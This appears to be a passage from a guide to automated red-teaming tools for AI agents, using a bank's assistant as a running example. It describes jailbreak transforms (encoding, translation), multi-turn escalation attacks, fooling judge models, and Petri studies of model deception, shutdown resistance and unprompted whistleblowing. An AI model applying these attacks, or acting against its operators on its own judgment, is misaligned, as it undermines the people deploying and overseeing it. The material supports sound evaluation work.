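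The main drawback is that the tests are hard to repeat. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same description produce different prompts. If 4 of 40 attacks succeed in March and 2 of 40 new attacks succeed in April, the agent may have improved or the new attacks may have been weaker.

Saving the prompts solves this. Promptfoo has one command that reruns a saved set and another that can generate a new one. It recommends the saved set for comparisons, and new prompts only when the setup has changed or the tester wants fresh ones. A saved set fits the application, but it has the same weakness as any other fixed attack set. If developers repair the bank's agent until it passes those 40 prompts, the repairs may work against few other attacks. A team can rerun the old set to measure change and generate a new one to look for problems that the old one missed.

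### Transforms

Testers use transforms because a safeguard may recognise a forbidden request in plain English but miss it in another form. A filter that blocks messages containing the word "investment", for example, won't recognise the word in Morse code.

Microsoft's 2024 paper on PyRIT describes several kinds of converters. Some follow a fixed rule, such as swapping letters for similar-looking symbols or encoding the text in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Others ask a language model to translate, shorten or rephrase the prompt, or to make it more persuasive. A third group turns text into speech or places it in an image, which tests whether safeguards for text also protect the target's other inputs. Garak's buffs can make similar changes, or they can leave the prompt alone and change the target's settings.

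Testers can stack transforms, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A tool might translate a question into Portuguese, make it more formal and then encode it. The order matters, because a translation model may not be able to translate encoded text.

Transforms that follow a fixed rule take little compute and usually give the same output every time. Those that use a language model can vary between runs, as generated attacks do. Either kind can also make an attack useless as a test. If the bank's agent can't read Morse code, it will reply that it doesn't understand, and the evaluator will record that it withstood the attack. A tester can detect this by applying the same transform to a harmless question, such as one about opening hours, and checking whether the agent answers it. Rephrasing has a different risk, which is that the new version may ask for something the bank allows.

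### Why a large number of tests can mislead

Transforms make it easy to advertise large numbers of tests. Suppose a tester has 50 base prompts that ask the bank's agent for investment advice and applies 20 transforms to each, one at a time. This gives 1,000 tests but only 50 different requests, all of which test the same rule.

Failures multiply in the same way. Suppose the agent has two faults. It doesn't apply its rule to messages in Base64, so all 50 prompts succeed in that form. It also handles one prompt, about saving for a grandchild, as an ordinary question about accounts, so that prompt succeeds in all 20 forms. One test involves both faults, so the tool reports 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 successful attacks. By sorting the failures first by transform and then by base prompt, the tester can see that the bank has only two faults to repair.

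The 1,000 results also contain less statistical information than 1,000 unrelated tests would. A standard formula for grouped data estimates how many independent tests they are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here N is the number of tests, m is the number of versions of each base prompt, and ρ measures how similar the results are for versions of the same prompt, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical results). With N = 1,000 and m = 20, the tests are equivalent to 1,000 independent tests if ρ is 0, about 95 if ρ is 0.5, and 50 if ρ is 1. The number would be lower still if prompts that share a transform also produced similar results.

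Stacking transforms inflates the count even faster. Twenty transforms allow 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so the same 50 prompts could produce 19,000 tests. The 45 attacks and 450 transforms that Dreadnode advertises would give 20,250 combinations if every transform worked with every attack. A buyer learns more from the number of different requests and the rules they test than from these totals.

### Multi-turn attacks

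In PyRIT, a basic multi-turn attack on the bank's agent would run like this.

1. The tester writes an objective, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular fund, and sets a maximum number of turns.
2. An attacker model writes the first message, and a transform may change it.
3. The agent replies.
4. An evaluator scores the reply against the objective.
5. If the evaluator reports success or the conversation has reached the maximum, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attacker model uses the conversation so far to write the next message.

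Microsoft tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a chatbot game built by the security company Lakera. Players try to make the chatbot reveal a password, and each of the ten levels adds protections. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The attacker model could use the full record of failed attempts, while Gandalf kept no memory of earlier messages. The game also made scoring unusually easy, because an evaluator can detect a password much more reliably than investment advice.

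Scenario, from the company LangWatch, gives the attacker model a plan to follow. Help Net Security's *Scenario* says the plan is based on the Crescendo attack and escalates in four phases. The conversation begins with friendly questions, moves on to hypothetical cases and claims of authority, and ends with direct pressure. After each exchange, a second model scores the attacker's progress and adjusts the approach. Against the bank's agent, the attacker model might start with questions about savings accounts and claim to be an auditor only after several ordinary answers.

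Scenario also wipes the target's memory between attempts, while the attacker model keeps a record of every failure. Rogerio Chaves, LangWatch's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that few testing tools account for this imbalance and compared most of them to checklists. The Gandalf test had the same imbalance in 2024, so the idea is less unusual than he suggests. The imbalance is partly realistic, because a customer whom the agent refuses can open a new chat and try again. But a bank may notice when one customer makes twenty similar attempts, and a test that resets the target each time leaves out that defence.

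The stopping rule has a large effect on the result. If every turn had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k turns would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, this is 23% for 5 turns, 40% for 10 and 79% for 30. Real turns aren't independent, since the attacker model uses what it has learned from earlier turns and the agent's refusals may make later refusals more likely. Still, a success rate for multi-turn attacks means little without the maximum number of turns.

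The same formula applies to the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the agent never breaks its rule, but after each reply the evaluator has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting success. Over ten turns, the tool has an 18% chance of recording a successful attack. A false report also ends the conversation, so the attacker model can't use the remaining turns to find a real weakness.

Multi-turn attacks can find failures that no single message would cause. They are harder to repeat than other generated attacks, because saving the messages doesn't help much. If the bank changes its agent and replays an old conversation, the third message may respond to something the new agent never said. Two agents tested with the same settings will also face different conversations. Each turn requires several calls to language models, which makes a run more expensive. Tests on AgentDojo in 2025 and 2026 suggest the extra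 effort can be worthwhile, since attacks that adapted to a defence succeeded where the standard attack had always failed.

### Petri, where a model plays the user and the environment

In the attacks described so far, the language model plays only the user, and the agent's tools and data come from the real application or a simulation that people have programmed. In Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a language model also simulates the tools and data. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to study tendencies in models themselves, such as deception, excessive flattery and resistance to being shut down.

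A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a plan, writes the target's system prompt, invents tools for the target and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. In a test of a banking assistant, it would invent the customer, accounts and balances. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the exchange lasts at most 30 turns by default, after which a judge model scores the transcript.

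This makes new situations quick to build, because researchers don't have to write the documents and build the tools for each version themselves. Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing by giving models routine work in fictional organisations and hiding evidence of wrongdoing in the documents. It varied how much freedom the system prompt gave the model, whether the leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was, and all three affected how often models tried to report it. Some models tried to report acts that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

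The clean water result also points to Petri's main weakness. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. If so, Petri's scenarios may show how a model behaves in a story, which could differ from how it behaves in real use. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which made it harder to compare with other models.

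Petri now has two ways to make its tests more realistic. A filter, which Meridian Labs leaves off by default, has another model rate what the auditor writes and rejects anything that scores too low. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software from a model's real deployment.

Neither removes the need for the auditor to keep its invented world consistent. If it gives an account two different balances, the target may act on the wrong one or conclude that the situation is fake. AgentDojo avoids this problem by using programmed tools, which require more work for each new environment. Returning to an earlier point in the conversation raises the same issue as allowing many turns, since a failure that Petri finds on the sixth branch took six attempts.

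Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that Petri would be independent of any AI developer. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without changing the other. Meridian Labs had reached version 3.0.9 by May 2026. The collection of seeds has grown from the 111 in Anthropic's first tests to more than 170. Meridian Labs still offers version 2.0 for download because some Python code written for it won't work with version 3.

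### What helper models demand

Helper models are the language models that a tool uses to write attacks, transform them or judge replies. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look harmful. A model will probably agree to play a customer who wants investment advice, but it is more likely to refuse to write messages that seek help with violence or fraud.

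An attacker model's refusal to write an attack can distort the results without causing an error. If the tool sends the refusal to the target as an attack, the target will probably give a harmless reply and the evaluator will record a pass. If the tool discards refusals, the most serious categories may end up with the fewest tests. Testers can catch both problems by reading a sample of the generated prompts and counting those in each category.

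Judge models can refuse too. Before version 3.0.6, a refusal by Petri's judge crashed the test in progress. Meridian Labs changed Petri to keep the transcript and leave the score empty. The missing scores may well belong to the worst conversations, so averaging the rest could make the target look better than it is. When the model behind the realism filter refuses, Petri approves the auditor's message without checking it.

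Meridian Labs also warns about blocked accounts. The attacker model's provider can block an account, as can the target's. A provider can also reject the attacks on arrival. When Derczynski and colleagues tested Cohere's models, the service rejected so many of the abusive prompts that they couldn't get full results.

One way around these problems is to run an open-weight model locally, perhaps one modified to refuse less, on hardware with enough memory. A model with P billion parameters, each stored in b bits, needs about P × b / 8 gigabytes for its weights alone. At 16 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs 140. Storing the larger model at 4 bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but many consumer graphics cards have 24 or less.

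A smaller model may fit but write less effective attacks, which would make the bank's agent look safer than it is. Small models can still be useful when trained for the job. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had got other models to misbehave. It drew abusive replies from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for Meta's OPT. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-2 would do against current ones. Garak can also add its own successful attacks to the training data, so the attacker model can improve with use.

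### What promptfoo sends, and to whom

The other way to avoid refusals is to let the tool's maker run the helper models, which means the maker receives details about the application. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the tool does this by default unless it finds an OpenAI key or a suitable ChatGPT login on the tester's machine.

| Setup | Who runs the helper models | What Promptfoo receives |
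|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI key or ChatGPT login | Promptfoo | The application's purpose, plugin settings and the tester's email address; for judging, also the attack prompt, the target's reply and the criteria |
| The tester's own OpenAI key | OpenAI, through the tester's account | Usually only usage statistics, plus the data for any plugins that run only on Promptfoo's servers |
| Remote generation off, with a local model | The tester | Usage statistics and licence checks, unless the tester blocks them |

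Promptfoo receives any passwords and keys that testers type into its forms for setting up a target, but it doesn't collect those stored in their environment variables. A separate command that creates poisoned documents for testing sends the complete documents to Promptfoo even if the tester has an OpenAI key.

When Promptfoo's servers judge the replies in a red-teaming run, prompts leave the user's machine, although Promptfoo's project page promises that evaluations run entirely on that machine and that prompts never leave it. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* describes sending red-team prompts as opt-in, but a tester apparently opts in just by starting such a run without a key or login.

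To turn off hosted generation, the tester sets `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION` to `true` and supplies another model. Changing only `redteam.provider` may not be enough, because Promptfoo explains that this setting controls which model judges the replies, while Promptfoo still writes the attacks. Usage statistics have a separate switch, `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY`. According to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*, setting it sends one last message to record the choice. Promptfoo also warns that these settings are not a firewall, so a team that must keep everything inside its network should also block outgoing connections.

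Turning off hosted generation also removes some of the tests. Promptfoo runs many of its multi-turn attacks and its plugins for harmful content, bias and several industries only on its own servers. The bank would lose the financial plugins and the plugin for prompt injection hidden in outside material, which are among the tests it needs most. It could write replacements or use another tool with a local model.

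OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo, and it now owns the company. A team that uses promptfoo to test an agent built on an Anthropic or Google model may therefore be sending the agent's purpose and replies to a company owned by its model supplier's competitor.

Promptfoo hasn't said publicly whether OpenAI receives this data. Its privacy notice, dated 13 March 2026, still names Promptfoo, Inc. as the company responsible and allows it to share personal information within its corporate group. The notice covers consumers and excludes information that Promptfoo processes for business customers, so the bank would have to check its own contract. Promptfoo also sells an edition that runs every plugin inside the customer's network and sends no data to outside servers.

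## How a tool decides that an attack succeeded

A run can produce thousands of replies, and people can read only some of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the evaluator's labels. For an agent, a program can often check the outcome directly, as AgentDojo does when it looks for a payment to the attacker's account. Investment advice leaves no such record, so the bank needs an evaluator that checks the agent's words for it, using either fixed rules or a judge model.

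### Keyword rules

A keyword rule searches the reply for listed phrases and returns a label. Some rules look for signs of success. Garak, for example, has detectors for a well-known family of jailbreaks that tell the model to put a particular marker in its answer, and these detectors report a success if the marker appears. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a detector of this kind recognises only the one problem its developers wrote it for. A model that gives the forbidden answer without the marker therefore passes the test.

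Other rules look for signs of refusal and count any reply without them as a success. One such rule in garak uses phrases taken from ChatGPT's refusals in a public collection of conversations.

Suppose a rule of this kind lists "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I'm not able to". A customer asks the bank's agent which fund to buy, and the agent replies, "That's a question for a qualified adviser. Shall I book you a call with one?" The agent has refused, but the reply contains none of the three phrases, so the rule records a successful attack. The rule can also miss a successful attack. If the agent writes, "I'm sorry to hear about your aunt. With that inheritance, I'd buy the Evergreen Growth Fund," the rule finds "I'm sorry" and records a refusal.

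A list of English phrases will also miss a refusal in Portuguese, unless the tool translates the reply first. Error messages and empty replies contain no refusal phrases either, so the tool needs to handle them separately. The keyword rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a provider's block or error message as a refusal and requires a successful reply to have at least ten characters. With 30 refusal phrases, it labelled about 215,000 replies almost instantly and at no cost, which helps explain why such rules remain common.

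These mistakes can greatly change the measured ASR. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used the majority vote of three experts as the correct label for each of 100 pairs of prompts and replies. A keyword rule agreed with the experts on 62 pairs, while GPT-4, acting as a judge model, agreed on 92. The published error rates imply that 38 of the attacks succeeded and that both evaluators caught 33 of them. The keyword rule also counted 33 of the 62 failed attacks as successes, compared with 3 for GPT-4. The keyword rule would therefore give an ASR of 66% and GPT-4 an ASR of 36%, when the true figure was 38%.

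### Code analysis and trained classifiers

Static code analysis examines a program without running it. CyberSecEval's detector checks the target's code against Meta's rules and returns any matches. It misses flaws that no rule covers and can flag code that is safe in context. For example, MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, is too weak to protect passwords but good enough to show that a download was accidentally damaged. A rule that flags every use of MD5 would treat both uses as insecure.

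A trained classifier is a small model that learns one distinction from labelled examples. Garak offers one that separates refusals from other replies, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It doesn't depend on an exact phrase, so it may recognise the offer to book a call with an adviser as a refusal. But it counts any other reply as a success. If the bank's agent misunderstands the question and gives the bank's opening hours, that counts as a successful attack even though the agent gave no investment advice.

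### Judge models

A judge model usually receives the attack's goal, the attack prompt, the target's reply and a rubric that defines success. The judge needs the goal because nothing in a friendly paragraph about funds shows that the bank forbids it. Garak includes a judge that receives each attack's goal and a general one that testers can configure.

The judge may return a yes or no, a category or a score. Microsoft designed PyRIT to support all three. A score needs a cut-off before it can count towards an ASR. The GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* rates replies from 1 to 10, where 1 means the target didn't comply at all. The tester decides whether a 6 counts as a success, and moving the cut-off changes the ASR even though the replies stay the same.

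Judge models can handle both replies that the keyword rule misclassified, but they make other mistakes. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes the ones that Microsoft's red team noticed in PyRIT. Its judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic, or that sounded dangerous but were harmless. They also missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite language. The bank's judge might therefore miss a reply that begins "I can't give investment advice" and then mentions that most customers in this position choose the Evergreen Growth Fund.

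The reply can also manipulate the judge, a risk that led AgentDojo's designers to avoid judge models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks designed to fool judge models got them to label every harmful reply as safe.

In ordinary use, judges fail more often on some subjects than on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared red-teamers' labels for 600 jailbreak attempts with those from a set-up of three automated evaluators. The labels matched for 89.0% of the attempts, but the evaluators missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks the red-teamers identified. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11.4% for hacking. The red-teamers weren't experts in these subjects, so some of their labels may be wrong, especially in biology.

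*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. Four specialised judge models were only slightly better than chance at matching human labels, and on some types of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. But people labelled only replies that another judge had marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, so the results apply to difficult cases and don't estimate accuracy over a whole run. The paper also gives the number of labelled replies as both 6,642 and 6,442, and in one place swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless replies.

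Some attacks make many attempts and keep whichever reply the judge marks as harmful. As in a multi-turn attack, each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. In the paper's results for one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for these false alarms.

### Replacing garak's evaluators

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about a complete red-teaming tool. The researchers work at Fujitsu, and some of them also took part in Brokman and colleagues' comparison of four tools. They reran garak with the same attacks and target replies and changed only the evaluator, so any change in the attack success rate (ASR) had to come from the evaluator.

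The study used version 0.13.2 of garak, in which 82% of the built-in evaluators follow rules and the rest use models. It tested 25 attack categories on three targets: Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each scan was repeated three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, which produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. A temperature of 0 kept random variation in the replies small.

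Garak's default evaluators labelled the replies first. Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI, then labelled the same replies as a judge, using one general rubric for all the categories. For each category, Erez and colleagues calculated the disagreement rate D, the share of replies that the two evaluators labelled differently:

D = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, with i running from 1 to N.

The symbols are the same as in the ASR formula, and E₁ and E₂ are the two evaluators. The term 1{…} equals 1 when their labels differ and 0 when they match. In the earlier example of 12 investment questions, the accurate evaluator and the cruder one disagreed about 5 refusals, so D was 5/12, or 0.42.

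D was above 0.05 in 22 of garak's 25 categories and above 0.50 in six. It ranged from 0.013 for Continuation, which tests whether a model will complete a slur, to 0.97 for Misleading, which tests whether it will go along with a false claim. The researchers chose the 0.05 cut-off themselves, but many categories were far above it.

The gap between two evaluators' ASRs can't be larger than D, but it can be much smaller if their disagreements cancel out. For example, if one evaluator marks only replies 1 to 3 as successes and the other marks only replies 4 to 6, both report 3 successes in 12, even though D is 0.50. Developers would then repair completely different failures depending on which evaluator they used, even though the ASR was the same.

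Erez and colleagues describe the consistency in the six worst categories as near random. That fits a D of about 0.50, as two coin flips would give, but not 0.97. Two evaluators that almost always give opposite labels are probably applying opposite or unrelated definitions of success.

#### Which evaluator was right

Disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one was wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It received the attack's goal, the prompt and the reply, but not the other evaluators' labels. They instructed it to identify the goal, check whether the reply fulfilled it in full or in part, and only then assign a label. They treated the verifier's label as correct and measured how often the other evaluators matched it in the 22 categories.

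Garak's defaults matched the verifier 72% of the time and the judge model 89%. These are averages across categories, and the categories differ widely.

| Category | What the attack tries to make the model do | Garak's default | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Go along with a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | Write malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | Engage with a controversial topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
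| Encoding | Act on encoded text | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Leak replay | Reproduce text from its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| AV/spam scanning | Produce test strings that security scanners recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Average of all 22 | | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Three categories account for most of the difference between the averages: Misleading, Malware generation and Divergence, where the default evaluators scored 37.0% and the judge 100%. Without these categories, the default evaluators average about 81% and the judge about 88%. Replacing the evaluators in a few categories would therefore give most of the benefit. Erez and colleagues found the same when they replaced the evaluators one at a time. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when they replaced the rest, which brought the added cost to $5.25 per scan.

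A default evaluator that is right 2% of the time is systematically wrong, since reversing its labels would make it right 98% of the time. Garak has a rule that looks for phrases in which a model contradicts a claim, but a model can correct a false claim in many other ways. Garak also has a trained classifier for such claims, so keyword matching may not be the only cause of the errors.

The default evaluators did better than the judge model in four categories. They led by 9.0 percentage points in Leak replay and by 7.5 in TAP, in which a program searches for a jailbreak by trying and discarding many versions. The other two differences were small. In Leak replay, the default evaluator can compare the reply with the original text, which a judge model with a general rubric may not have.

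Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote among three judge models. Individually, GPT-4o scored 85.3%, Microsoft's Phi-4 82.0% and Grok-4.1 89.3%. The vote scored 88.1%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone. Voting corrects one judge's mistake only when the other two classify that reply correctly, and here the two weaker judges could outvote the best one.

#### How far to trust the verifier

All these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels. To check them, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The verifier counted 10 failed attacks as successes and missed 4 real successes.

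This check supports the main result, because the judge would still be ahead even if every one of the verifier's mistakes had favoured it. If the verifier was wrong on 7% of replies, the default evaluators' true accuracy would be at most about 79%, and the judge's at least about 82%. This bound applies only to the overall averages. The 200 replies covered 25 categories, and an average of eight replies per category is too few to show how well the verifier did in any one of them. Its mistakes were also concentrated in Encoding, Topic and ANSI escape, so the scores for those categories are particularly uncertain.

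The human check was also less independent because its only annotator was one of the researchers. Several annotators with no stake in the result would have given better evidence and shown how often people disagree. The verifier and the judge may also make the same mistakes, since both are large language models that follow written rubrics. If both accept the same bad reply, the study counts the judge as correct.

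The published accuracy and disagreement figures are also hard to reconcile for two categories. In AV/spam scanning, the defaults matched the verifier on every reply and the judge on 97.8%, so the verifier and judge can have disagreed on only 2.2% of replies. Yet this is one of the 22 categories in which they reportedly disagreed on more than 5%. Snowball has the same problem, with scores of 99.0% and 99.3%. The accuracy and disagreement figures may cover different replies.

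Erez and colleagues tested only garak, so their percentages don't apply to PyRIT, promptfoo or Giskard. The problem probably affects those tools too, because they also calculate their scores from an evaluator's labels.

### Correcting a success rate for the evaluator's mistakes

To tell whether an attack success rate (ASR) is too high or too low, a tester needs the evaluator's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), because accuracy alone doesn't show this. The TPR is the share of real successes that the evaluator detects, and the FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes.

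If π is the true success rate, the evaluator marks a share TPR × π of all attacks correctly as successes and a share FPR × (1 − π) wrongly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this relationship to calculate the ASR that a tool should report on average:

observed rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

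Statisticians have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for judge models.

The following inputs are illustrative and don't come from any particular tool. An evaluator reports that 30% of attacks on the bank's agent succeeded. It catches 63% of the real successes and wrongly flags 10% of the failures. The true rate is then

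(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.63 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.53 ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

In a run of 1,000 attacks, about 377 would really have succeeded. The evaluator would catch about 238 of these, miss the other 139, and wrongly count 62 of the 623 failures as successes. It would report 300 successes in total, so its ASR would be too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the evaluator's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. Precision here is 238/300, or 79%, so the corrected rate would be 24%, further from the truth than the original 30%. This method removes false successes without adding back missed ones, which the researchers could not measure because people had labelled only replies that a judge had already flagged.

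The full correction needs a sample of human-labelled replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use this sample to estimate both rates and a confidence interval for the result. The interval can be wide. If the 63% came from 100 real successes, the TPR could plausibly lie between about 53% and 73%, and the corrected ASR between about 32% and 46%, even if the FPR were known exactly.

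The formula's result becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If the observed rate is below the FPR, the result is negative. This can happen by chance in a small run, or because the TPR and FPR were measured on replies unlike those in the test.

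*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with agents that handle customers' transactions, in which a judge model reported no failures. If the evaluator has no false positives, the formula turns an observed rate of zero into a true rate of zero, whatever the TPR. But a judge that can't recognise a particular kind of failure will report zero no matter how often it happens. Only people who read some of the conversations can tell whether the judge missed failures or there were none.

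The correction also assumes that the evaluator has the same error rates in the labelled sample and in the test. *AI Security Leaderboard* found large differences in these rates between subjects. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two evaluators often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. The bank should therefore take its sample from its own agent and the attacks it plans to use, and check the rates again when it changes either.

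### Checking an evaluator before relying on it

Many judge models output explanations with their labels, which makes the labels quicker to check. When PyRIT extracted a password from the Gandalf game, its judge reported that the reply contained a secret word with spaces between the letters, which a person can confirm at a glance. But an explanation can sound convincing even when the label is wrong, because it is only text that the judge generated.

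PyRIT also lets testers check its evaluators, which it calls scorers, against human grades. Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and replies, which Song describes as the answer key. Some of the data tests yes-or-no judgments about whether an attack achieved its objective, and the rest tests scores for how harmful a reply is, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

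For yes-or-no scorers, PyRIT treats the human graders' majority vote as the correct label and reports accuracy, precision, recall (also called the TPR) and F1, which combines precision and recall. For graded scorers, PyRIT's *Scorer Evaluations* lists measures including the average distance from the human score and how well the human graders agreed with each other.

PyRIT stores these results under an identifier that depends on the scorer's model, instructions, rubric and temperature. Changing the rubric creates a new identifier, so the old accuracy figures don't carry over to the untested scorer. When a stored result exists, PyRIT's scanner displays it next to the attack results. Testers can run their own scorers, including ones built outside PyRIT, on the same data. The bank would still have to add its own examples, because Microsoft's data covers general harms but not the bank's rule on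 investment advice.

Garak publishes similar figures for some of its detectors. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks them by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The evaluator in the example above has a precision of 79% and a recall of 63%, so its F1 is 0.70. Garak would rate it "good", although it misses more than a third of the successful attacks. Recall is a better measure for a team that cares most about missed attacks. Garak also takes some of its reference labels from language models, so its figures partly share the weakness of Erez and colleagues' study.

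A custom rubric can prevent some mistakes. Erez and colleagues gave their judge the same general instructions in every category and suggest that category-specific ones might work better. The bank could specify in its rubric that naming a fund to buy counts as advice, even after a disclaimer, but explaining what a fund is doesn't. To test the rubric, two employees can label the same 50 replies separately. Where they disagree, the bank probably needs to clarify its rule before it changes the judge. In garak's Topic category, no evaluator matched the verifier on more than 62.5% of replies, which may mean that the definition of success is unclear.

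Human reviewers should read replies that the evaluator marked as failed attacks as well as those it marked as successes. In the run of 1,000 attacks, a reviewer might read 100 of the 300 reported successes and 100 of the 700 reported failures, and find that 79 of the first group and 20 of the second were successes. Each reply in the first group stands for 3 in the full run, and each in the second stands for 7, so the full run contains about 237 successes that the evaluator caught and 140 that it missed. This gives a true-positive rate of 63% and a true success rate of 38%. Without the weighting, the true-positive rate would appear to be 80% (79 of 99).

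## Reading and comparing the reported scores

Two tools that both work as intended can report very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model, because they send different attacks and may count attempts differently. The clearest example is a 2024 comparison of garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval by Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu, published at a 2025 workshop on responsible AI engineering.

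### Four tools and four models in 2024

Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 attack prompts from the four tools against four models. Each tool had some attacks that the researchers classed as jailbreaks, with these success rates:

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73.0% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% | 9.0% |
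| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% |

A company that had scanned GPT-4o only with garak would have concluded that jailbreaks usually worked on it, whereas one that had used only Giskard would have concluded that they rarely did.

The order of the models varied less across tools than their rates did. Command R had the highest rate with every tool except PyRIT, and Llama 3 had the lowest with every tool except Giskard. With Giskard, GPT-4o had the lowest rate by only two prompts, as 7 of the 90 prompts succeeded against it and 9 succeeded against Llama 3.

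The gaps probably arose mainly because "jailbreak" covered different attacks in each tool. Brokman and colleagues sorted the attacks into categories themselves and acknowledged that the attacks varied widely. Garak's category included role-play prompts, encoded text and questions that a model should refuse. Giskard's included a test that adds control characters, such as backspace, to a message and checks whether the reply changes much, which can happen without the reply breaking any rule.

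The code generation category has the same problem. GPT-4o's rate was 65% in garak and 19.5% in CyberSecEval. Garak's prompts were requests for malware, while many of CyberSecEval's were ordinary programming tasks that might lead to insecure code. Garak's malware evaluator is also among those Erez and colleagues later found unreliable.

Attack sets may contain requests that a model can safely answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, they judged that answering one of the ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven requests were borderline and that two were harmless. Answering the harmless requests raises a model's ASR even though those answers are safe.

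Setup may also have affected the results. Some attacks in PyRIT and Giskard were not ready to run, so the researchers built them from the tools' instructions. Another team could have built somewhat different attacks from the same instructions.

#### Evaluator errors and doubtful margins

Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' own. The tools misjudged up to 37% of the successful attacks.

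In one case, a model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Giskard's rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it recorded the attack as failed. In another case, Giskard made the opposite mistake. A model refused to explain how to break into a school's computers, but Giskard's requirements, written by a language model, included offering users a way to report problems. The refusal didn't offer one, so Giskard counted it as a successful attack.

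Leaving out replies whose outcome was ambiguous made the labels more reliable, but it probably also made the evaluators look better than they would in a complete run, which includes the difficult cases.

Each ASR also has a margin of error that reflects how reliable the evaluator was. For jailbreaks on GPT-4o, the margin was 16.8 percentage points with garak and 8.9 with PyRIT. That puts garak's rate between about 38% and 72% and PyRIT's between 0% and 18%. The ranges don't overlap, so evaluator errors alone probably don't explain the gap between the two tools.

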